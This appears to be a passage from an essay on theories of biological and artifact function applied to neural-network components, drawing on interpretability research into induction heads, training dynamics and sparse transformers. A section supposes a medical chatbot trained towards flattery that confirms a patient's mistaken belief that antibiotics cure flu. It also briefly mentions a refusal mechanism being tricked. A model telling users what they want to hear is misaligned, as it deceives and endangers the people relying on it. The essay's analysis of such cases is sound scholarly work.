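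*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) restates a definition Ruth Millikan first published in 1984, which bases an item's function on its ancestry. Roughly, an item has *F* as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did *F*, and it exists partly because they did *F*. Today's hearts exist because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. A diseased heart is still a copy of those hearts, so it has the function of pumping even though it fails to perform it.

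A can opener that won't open any can is still for opening cans. Millikan's account allows for this, which she regards as its main advantage over accounts based on what a thing can do now. Conversely, on Cummins's account clouds arguably have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose.

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) defines a part's function as the activity that contributed to its being reproduced or retained more than others in a population. The theory doesn't require a part to be copied, because the synapses in a brain don't multiply the way hearts do when animals reproduce. Garson had earlier applied this definition to neural selection. If a brain keeps one synapse and loses another because of what each does, the one it keeps can gain a new function within a single lifetime.

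### Design and use

On the simplest design account, a thing's function is what its maker intended it to do. Cummins set such intentions aside as irrelevant to most of science, but one of the paper's examples shows why users may matter as well as makers. Suppose the pointer of a sundial is a piece of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time may well be its function now, though nobody put it there for that.

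On this account, a natural heart has no function until someone finds a use for it or its effects. A doctor who listens for a faulty valve gives the heart's sound a use. An artificial heart has the function of pumping from the start, and it malfunctions if it stops.

| Account | Pumping | Sound | A heart that can't pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | A function, relative to an analysis of circulation | A function only relative to an analysis that needs it | Has no pumping function |
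| Selected effect | A function, because earlier hearts survived through pumping | A side effect | Still has the function, and malfunctions |
| Design or use | A function of an artificial heart | A function if someone uses it | Malfunctions if someone made it to pump |

### Does training select?

The selected-effect account can apply to a learned component only if training is a kind of selection. At each step, the training program changes every weight by a rule that in its simplest form is

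new *w* = *w* − η × slope,

where the slope is how fast the loss rises as *w* increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight, *w* = 0.5. The input is 2, the output is 2*w* and the desired output is 3. The loss is the squared error, so

loss = (2*w* − 3)² = 4

slope = 4 × (2*w* − 3) = −8.

With η = 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the loss falls to 1.44. A second weight attached to an input of 0 would not affect the loss, so its slope would be 0 and it would not change. Training therefore changes each weight according to how that weight affects the loss.

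A breeder could get the same information by testing two copies of the network. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the copies have losses of 4.84 and 3.24, so the breeder would keep the second. The difference in loss divided by the difference in weight is −1.6/0.2 = −8, exactly the slope that the training program calculated. But the program never made the two copies, so it didn't arrive at the weight of 0.9 by discarding worse variants.

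The slope measures what a slightly different weight would have done, which matters for any account that relies on what a part or its ancestors actually did. A neuron that never activates has a slope of 0 for all its weights, so under the simple rule it survives training without ever having done anything. A very useful weight that has reached its best value also has a slope of 0. Surviving to the end of training therefore can't show that a component was useful.

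Weight decay, the pressure towards smaller weights, makes training look more like selection. The rule becomes

new *w* = *w* − η × (slope + λ*w*),

where λ sets the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.5, a useless weight shrinks by 2.5% at each step and has lost 92% of its size after 100 steps. If training keeps repeating the example above, the useful weight settles at about 1.41, slightly below the ideal 1.5. There, the benefit of a larger weight exactly balances the decay. The network keeps this weight because of what it does, which is close to Garson's idea of retention.

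A population is harder to find. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, describes one as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. The components of a single network partly fit that description. If another component in the example already supplied 1.5 of the desired output, the slope for our weight would be −2 instead of −8, so training would change it much less. But training keeps rewriting all the components instead of keeping some and discarding the rest, so it is unclear what the surviving individuals are.

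Laboratories sometimes select among whole networks, for example by training 20 versions and releasing the best. But if all 20 contain curve detectors, this selection can't explain why the released network has them.

Millikan also allows an item to get a function from the device that made it. Engineers wrote the training program to lower the loss by producing suitable weights, so the components it produces might inherit that purpose. But every component would inherit the same one. Curve detectors and colour detectors would both have the function of lowering the loss, and this would not establish that curve detectors are for detecting curves.

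Training counts as selection under a loose definition, which requires only that a part persist because of its effects, at least when something like weight decay removes useless parts. Training does not meet a stricter definition, which requires successful variants to outlast or outreproduce others. The loose definition is informative enough for a catalogue because readers would learn which effect explains why a component has its present weights, even if biologists would hesitate to call the process selection.

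### Selected to represent what?

Most philosophers who apply selected effects to AI want to know what a network's internal states represent. They start from teleosemantics, a group of theories that explain what a state represents in terms of its function. If a pattern of neural activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, its function in today's frogs is to carry that information, so it represents flies. Similarly, if training kept a learned feature because it tracked something, the feature might represent that thing.

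In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this to language models. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a process such as evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. A model's states meet the first condition indirectly, through text written by people who live in the world. In a 2026 restatement, they argue mainly from fine-tuning that the second condition is met. When developers fine-tune a model for factual accuracy, success depends on what the world is like, and states that help the model give true answers persist.

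*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) tentatively suggests that, in narrow domains such as board games, training a model to predict text may be enough to favour internal states that track the domain. It describes a 2022 model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. A separate classifier could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Information about which squares are occupied helps a model predict legal moves, so training would tend to favour states that carry it. Goldstein and Levinstein contend that the training of language models meets the selection condition. Patrick Butlin had also defended a history-based approach in 2023.

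*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disagrees about what training selects for. It argues that features in a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and people's annotations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, doubts that teleosemantics applies to language models at all, because the theory became credible by explaining creatures without language. Evolution selected those creatures for feeding and fleeing, while training selects language models for using language adequately.

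Suppose the people who rate a model's answers all wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and fine-tuning strengthens a feature that activates on true statements and on this false one. Its activation on the false statement is a mistake if the feature represents truth, but correct if it represents what people believe. Both labels predict the same activations, so no test of the finished network could settle which is right. Testing the feature on many common misconceptions would at least show how closely it follows belief where belief and truth differ.

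Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training may lead a model to track features of the world that don't match human concepts. A label in an English catalogue, such as "true statements", could then be only the closest available phrase for what a component tracks.

### Functions from deployment

Learned components are parts of products, so their functions might come from people's intentions. However, no engineer intended a particular neuron to do anything. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions that come from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

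Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the philosophy and psychology conference ESPP 2026, replies that people's intentions can indirectly give a component a function. A system has the deployment function of doing *G* if people design, deploy or use it to do *G*. One of its components has the deployment function of doing *F* if it contributes to *G* by doing *F*, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

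Williams draws a comparison with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams therefore counts forming the structures as a function of the minerals.

This is Cummins's definition with the restriction that people must want the system to do *G*. The restriction excludes clouds and supplies a standard that the causal-role account lacks. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions is supposed to answer them correctly, whatever its training rewarded. A component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning, and one that should carry information about something but doesn't can misrepresent it. Williams also argues that the account suits interpretability researchers, who mostly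 want to know how a model performs its present tasks and why it fails at them. The training history is largely irrelevant to those questions.

By the definition, a component has a function because it contributes, but a broken component may contribute nothing. The account therefore still needs a way to identify the broken component's usual contribution. An engineer could compare a weak concrete block with sound ones. In a network, the natural comparison is with the same component on other inputs or in an undamaged copy of the model. Neither comparison helps with a component that never worked on any input, and such a component probably has no deployment function.

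People may also want different things from the same model. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, then the components that make the letters convincing have a function in fraud. Listing that function is harmless as long as the entry makes clear whose use it describes.

### One induction head on every account

When "Vera" appears again in a text that earlier contained "Vera Ross", an induction head raises the score of "Ross". On the causal-role account, the head's function depends on which of the model's abilities is under analysis. If that ability is continuing repeated text, the head's function is to copy the token that followed last time. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, similar heads have a different function, which is to help later heads locate the first mention of a name. A causal-role theorist can accept both functions and has no reason to treat copying as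 the "real" one.

On the selected-effect account, the head's function might be copying. Biologists call a trait's useful effect an exaptation if selection didn't originally produce the trait for that effect, and in a later paper Millikan treats exaptations as a kind of Cummins function. Locating names could be an exaptation of a head that training built for copying. But GPT-2's training text also contained many sentences in which locating a name would help, so that effect may have shaped the head as well. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, but that doesn't show which history is correct. Each training step averages over many examples, so researchers could record roughly how much of the change in a head's weights came from repeated phrases and how much from other text.

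On Hurshman's view, the head has no design function, because no engineer planned it. On Williams's view, the head gets a function from how the model is used. If lawyers use the model to answer questions about contracts, the head contributes by copying names out of them. If an advertising agency uses the same model to write slogans without repeated phrases, copying doesn't help and the head has no function there.

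The accounts also differ on what counts as a fault. Suppose a contract names "Vera Ross" and then "Vera Lind", and the head copies "Ross" when the right answer is "Lind". The head has done what it always does, so it has not malfunctioned on either the causal-role or the selected-effect account. On the deployment account, whether it malfunctioned depends on how we describe its contribution, because it succeeded at copying an earlier continuation but failed at supplying the right surname.

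Suppose instead that engineers compress the model by rounding its weights, and the head can no longer find the earlier "Vera". On the causal-role account, the head has lost its function. On the selected-effect account, it still has the function but can't perform it. The same is true on the deployment account, as long as the uncompressed model is the standard of comparison.

### A part that works well and does harm

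Fine-tuning often rewards answers that people rate highly, and people may rate agreement highly even when they are wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that models learn in part "to tell people what they want to hear". For example, a neuron that makes a medical chatbot agree with its users could lower the loss throughout fine-tuning and later lead the chatbot to confirm a patient's mistaken belief that antibiotics cure flu.

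On the selected-effect account, this neuron is working properly, because it does exactly what training kept it for. The causal-role account gives it a function in both the chatbot's ability to please users and its tendency to mislead them, but gives no basis for saying which of these matters. On the deployment account, a chatbot that people use for sound medical advice is failing at its job. The neuron gets in the way of that job, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it never contributed to sound advice and so has no such function to fail at.

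An auditor can't find this neuron by looking for broken parts under any of the accounts. Under the deployment account, the auditor at least has a reason to ask which components work against what people want from the system, though the answer can differ between people. If the company deploys the chatbot to keep users talking, flattery contributes to that goal, and the neuron has a function for the company that works against the patient.

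### An exact copy that nobody trained

When a company copies a model's weights to another computer, the new network's history includes the original network and what its components did. A selected-effect theorist can therefore say that the copied components inherit the functions of the originals. The hard case is a network that has the same weights by pure chance. If each of a million weights has 16 bits, a random number generator would produce all of them with a probability of 1 in 2^16,000,000. This will never happen, but defenders of each account still have to say what it implies about such a network.

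On the causal-role account, the chance network's components have all the functions of the original's. Every ablation and patching experiment would give the same result in both networks. On the selected-effect account, the chance network's components have no functions. Millikan accepts this conclusion for a molecule-for-molecule double of a person. The double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its proper function. Many people find that absurd. Millikan replies that the double is like fool's gold, because it has the marks by which people recognise functions but lacks what underlies them. And nothing nearly that complicated has ever come into being without the right kind of history, so the marks are reliable in practice.

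That reply is harder to defend for neural networks, because some working networks were never trained, such as Olah's hand-written curve detectors and the transformers that Tracr compiles from programs. Someone wrote their components for a purpose, so the components have design functions, which Millikan's theory can also count as proper functions. None of these functions came from training, so a rule that every function in a network comes from training would exclude the networks whose functions people know best.

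On the deployment account, the chance network has no functions until somebody uses it. Its components then have the same deployment functions as those of a trained copy doing the same job.

### What catalogue entries claim

A researcher given the chance network could fill in nearly the whole catalogue without noticing anything unusual. Entries record what activates a component and what happens when someone changes it, and the researcher could work out both from the weights alone. Catalogue entries therefore describe causal-role functions, even when their wording suggests otherwise.

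Under Cummins's definition, a function is always relative to an ability that the component helps to explain, so a catalogue entry has to name that ability. GPT-2 small's head 10.7 is a "negative name mover" in an analysis of the indirect-object task, and a copy suppressor in an analysis of how the model predicts ordinary text. A component can also have a function without being necessary for the ability. Cummins points out that the left kidney has the function of removing waste even though a healthy right kidney could do the work alone. Similarly, if self-repair hides the effect of removing a head, the head may still have the function listed in its entry.

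The example of circulatory noise helps rule out trivial entries. Explaining a model's tendency to write "John" by a late neuron that adds "John" only replaces a large effect with a smaller one of the same kind. Explaining curve detection by the arrangement of line detectors is more informative, because line detectors are simpler than a curve detector and their positions account for much of how it detects curves.

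Other wording needs other evidence:

| Wording | Sense | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Lowers the score of a word that earlier components predict again" | Causal role | Tests on the finished network |
| "Exists to prevent unwanted copying" | Selected effect | Copies of the network saved during training, and signs that this effect shaped the weights |
| "Should stop this product from repeating itself" | Design or use | A statement of what the product is for, and tests showing that the head contributes to it |

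Changing "lowers" to "exists to lower" in an entry turns a description of a present effect into an unchecked claim about history. Even a checked history can be misleading. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs selected for flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection. The same problem arises with Cammarata's "iy" neuron, which first detected two letters and later a whole phrase. Its earliest use explains how it began, but different effects may have preserved it late in training.

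Design language can also suggest a reliability that no one has established. "Safety neuron" sounds like a part that an engineer installed and tested, like a safety valve, even if the neuron merely activates on dangerous requests. An entry that says only what the neuron does leaves open whether anything still uses its signal.

A drawback of limiting entries to causal roles is that they can't describe a component as faulty. To say that a refusal mechanism malfunctions when someone tricks the model, an auditor needs a standard from outside the network, such as the developers' policy on dangerous requests. If the entry doesn't state the standard, readers may assume that a component works correctly when it does what training selected for, and the flattery neuron in the medical chatbot meets that standard.

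## How do learned parts differ from engineered and evolved ones?

Engineers can tell whether a part of a device is faulty by checking it against its specification. The designers of a computer processor wrote down what each part should do, from the arithmetic unit down through its adders and logic gates to individual transistors. They also drew each part's boundary on the chip and named it. Learned components and brain cells have no such documentation, so researchers have to work out their functions by experiment.

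### Lesions in a known processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' experiments on a device that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor in the Apple I computer. One experiment imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording locked each transistor in turn in its "on" state and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

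| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

It would be badly wrong to call some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry a 1 when both inputs are 1, and of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong gives that adder two 1s, in its start-up code. Disabling the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same sum, which would surprise anyone who relied on the label.

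Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording show five such transistors and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to that brightness. They suspect the pattern reflects differences between stages of the game.

An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording regard this as superficially impressive but far from an understanding of the processor. The result is still fairly good for cataloguing functions, because some of the groups matched real ones. One group contained transistors that hold stored values, and two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The lesions revealed no functions like these.

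Labels such as "mathematics head" have the same weakness as "Donkey Kong transistor", because they depend on which tasks the researchers chose to test. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have revealed more if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can often set up similarly narrow tests, such as using repeated random tokens to isolate copying or drawn curves to isolate curvature.

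The processor is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network, since each transistor has only three terminals, while an artificial neuron may have thousands of inputs. The lesion test was also crude, because a transistor whose loss ruined the game a minute after the start would have counted as having no effect.

### How biologists sort brain cells

Neuroscientists have no design to compare their results with, so they compare different kinds of measurement. They classify neurons mainly by four criteria:

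- **Shape:** how the cell's fibres branch and which regions they reach.
- **Gene expression:** which genes the cell is using, as measured from its RNA.
- **Electrical behaviour:** how much current makes the cell fire, and in what pattern.
- **Connections:** which cells it receives signals from and sends them to.

A method called Patch-seq measures the first three in the same cell. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* describes its use on more than 1,300 neurons from mice. Researchers attached an electrode to each neuron, recorded its response to a series of currents and filled it with a dye-like substance that later revealed its shape. They then sequenced its RNA. This let them assign the neurons to 77 types that earlier researchers had defined by gene expression, and see how each type looks and fires. They recovered the shapes of only about half the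 cells.

The mouse retina is the best example of different methods finding the same cell types. Over about 25 years, researchers had defined 13 types of bipolar cell there by shape and position. According to *The Human Cell Atlas*, an analysis of gene expression in 31,000 of these cells automatically found the same 13 types. It also found two new types, each of which turned out to have a distinctive shape. We would not expect gene expression to produce the same groups if the 13 types were only a convenient way to sort drawings.

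However, the criteria aren't fully independent, because a neuron's molecules influence its shape, connections and electrical behaviour (Beau, 2025, *Studying Neural Cell Types to Understand Neural Function*). Agreement among them therefore suggests that the cells in a type share a common cause, which would also make a family of network components a natural kind.

The criteria agree less well in other parts of the brain. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* reports that one kind of deep-layer cell forms a single group when sorted by shape and synapses, but three when sorted by gene expression. Beau notes that neurons can also vary continuously, without clear gaps between types. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* notes that even classifications based only on molecules sometimes differ between research groups.

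### What a network offers instead

Artificial neurons have no genes, and all the neurons in a layer follow the same formula. They differ only in their weights, so most of the biologists' criteria have only rough equivalents.

| Criterion for brain cells | Closest equivalent for a network component |
|---|---|
| Shape and position | Its layer, since its number within the layer is arbitrary |
| Gene expression | None |
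| Electrical behaviour | Its activations on chosen inputs |
| Connections | The weights it reads with and the weights it writes with |
| Developmental origin | Its history during training |

Agreement between these criteria is sometimes weaker evidence than it seems. A neuron's activation is calculated from its input weights and the previous layer's activations, so if the neuron's weights and activations appear to disagree, someone has misread one of them. Comparing them is a good check on the researcher's reading, as it was for the curve detectors, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that the neuron belongs to a natural type.

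The vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream is more informative, because training adjusts it separately from the input weights. A neuron that detects talk of dates doesn't have to raise the scores of year tokens, so if it does, that supports labeling it a date neuron. If it doesn't, the label could still be right, because some neurons suppress what they detect.

A complete map of the connections is not enough to explain how a nervous system or a neural network works. He et al. give the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map did not explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. For a neural network, such a map is available from the start.

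### Heads that develop in stages

Learned parts can also be classified by their training history, a little like classifying cells by their developmental origin. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model through training. The model learned common pairs of tokens first and then longer combinations, before developing previous-token heads and finally induction heads.

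For each head, they estimated a measure of complexity:

complexity = *n*β × (average loss after changing the head's weights − loss with the trained weights).

Here *n* is the number of text samples and β is a constant the researchers choose. They changed the weights at random, favouring changes that raise the loss only slightly. If a head's weights can vary in many ways without much effect on the loss, the head takes little information to specify and its complexity is low.

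The curves for different heads started out similar and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a clustering program, and the groups matched types they had identified separately by what the heads do. For example, previous-token heads developed like other previous-token heads. Biologists look for this kind of agreement, but the model is very small and nobody knows the true values of the complexity measure.

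The model's two induction heads had also specialised, despite sharing a label. They had almost the same complexity on ordinary text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. Removing that head mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

Head 7 of the first layer also changed function during training. At 8,500 steps, it helped to predict one set of common token combinations. By the end, at 50,000 steps, removing it mostly affected predictions of closing brackets, apparently because it had begun to supply information to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. A catalogue entry based on the earlier checkpoint would no longer have been correct.

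Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same model by measuring how small changes to each head's weights affected the prediction of particular tokens. They took a head to support a prediction if changes that made the model worse overall made it especially bad at that prediction, and to oppose the prediction if such changes improved it. This gave 16 numbers for each token, one per head. A program then drew a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

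Early in training, different kinds of tokens were mixed together on the map. As the induction heads formed, repeated phrases separated from the rest. Spaces that follow long runs of other spaces also formed a group, which the researchers named the "spacing fin". They think the model has learned to count spaces, but they haven't explained how, and the ability doesn't seem to depend on just a few heads.

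In three more training runs, different heads took on jobs such as induction, but the maps looked much alike. The researchers call this similarity a universal body plan. The comparison with embryology needs some care because tokens, not parts of the network, correspond to cells, so the map sorts pieces of text and only indirectly the network's parts.

Training history can also distinguish features that look alike at the end of training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models at seven points in training and matched features with similar activations across those points. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. In the larger model, removing these together raised the loss by 0.52. Removing the same number of features with shorter histories but similar breadth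 at the end of training raised it by 0.14. In the smaller model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error.

Separately trained autoencoders learn partly different features even from the same activations, so some features that seemed to appear or disappear may have been in the model all along. The features that persisted may also be the ones that autoencoders find most reliably.

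### Leftovers and by-products

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, argues that looking only at finished networks can make researchers see a purpose where there is none. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra compares some components to the human tailbone because they may have been useful early in training and lost their function since. Others may be side effects that were never useful. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis at several points in training.

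A learned part can look essential when it isn't. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on such selectivity. In one network, accuracy rose by more than 2%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and when they almost eliminated it, accuracy fell by about 2%.

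So networks can do well without these neurons, but a network that has them may still use them. The experiment doesn't show that the neurons were more useful earlier in training, as "leftover" implies.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence of a leftover. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that the brackets nest properly or just that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A cruder rule, accepting any string that starts with an opening bracket, would often fail.

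| String | Proper nesting | Equal numbers | First symbol | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `((()` | Reject | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| `())(` | Reject | Accept | Accept | No |
| `)(()` | Reject | Accept | Reject | No |

All the networks learned to classify the familiar kinds of string almost perfectly. On unfamiliar strings, however, some one-layer networks followed the first-symbol rule, which they could not have been using on the familiar ones. Other networks seemed to pass through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the network still contains a circuit for the rule but has learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. They saw this only in networks trained without weight decay, which fits the idea that weight decay removes unused circuits. They inferred the circuit from behaviour and did not isolate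 it.

A leftover component may be harmless in every ordinary test and still control what the network does in an unusual situation. An entry marked "no function" should therefore list the inputs the researchers tried.

Some components look useless for a different reason. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why language models compute features that don't help to predict the next token. They describe two causes:

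- **Pre-caching.** A later token may need the feature, as when an induction head uses what a previous-token head recorded earlier in the text.
- **Circuit sharing.** A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position may also appear where it doesn't.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The model represents even squares that can't affect the next move, though less accurately than the others. They retrained the model, split each update by its source, and found that circuit sharing contributed most to these features and pre-caching somewhat less. The part of the updates that came from predicting the immediate next move had no clear effect.

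To call a component a leftover, researchers would need to show that removing it mattered earlier in training and no longer does. They would also have to check whether removing it affects later tokens or unfamiliar inputs.

### Training networks to have separable parts

Engineers could also try to make learned parts more like designed ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models whose weights are mostly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a concept is less likely to spread across many neurons.

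The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

One circuit decides whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

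1. A neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. So the components are easier to separate than usual, but they are not isolated, and some also respond to other things in ordinary code.

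Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the sparse model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a sparse model can sometimes reveal how a dense one works.

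Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested even smaller parts. They removed single weights and had a language model describe the text on which each removal changed the predictions. A description passed if putting the weight back only where the description applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and putting it back only everywhere else undid at most 25%.

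In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had descriptions that passed reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The test resembles the transistor experiment, but it uses varied text of the kind each model was trained on instead of three games. Most of the sparse models' weights still have no reliable description, and the descriptions that pass state only when a weight matters, not what it does.

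The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they require. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as for dense models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. The researchers don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones, and have had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

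Sparse training gives parts clearer boundaries but no specification. Training still determines what each part does, and Gao and colleagues needed about a day of work to understand each of the three circuits they examined by hand. Every part of a network compiled from a program has a specification, but compiling one requires someone who already knows how to write the program.

### The three kinds of part compared

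| | Engineered: a processor | Evolved: a brain | Learned: a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Designers write one for each module | None | A loss for the whole network, but nothing for individual parts |
| Boundaries | Marked on the design | Clear between cells, but sometimes gradual between types | Exact for neurons and heads, but one function may span many of them |
| Redundancy | Often little; any one of 1,560 transistors could stop all three games | Different molecules can do the same job | Other components often compensate when one is missing |
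| Reuse | Planned, as when every program uses the same adder | Unplanned; one molecule can do several jobs | Unplanned across tasks, but built in across positions in a text |
| Leftovers | Possible, but the design helps to identify them | Known examples, such as the tailbone | Some evidence in small networks |
| Access for experiment | Complete in a simulation | Limited, and nobody can rerun evolution | Complete for anyone who has the weights; training can be rerun if the data and settings are available |

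Learned parts have no specification, but access to the model and its training partly makes up for this. Rofin and colleagues could trace a feature's origin because they could retrain the model from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. Biologists can't rerun a species' evolution, and most outside researchers can't retrain commercial models this way either. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share copies of a model saved partway through training, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.
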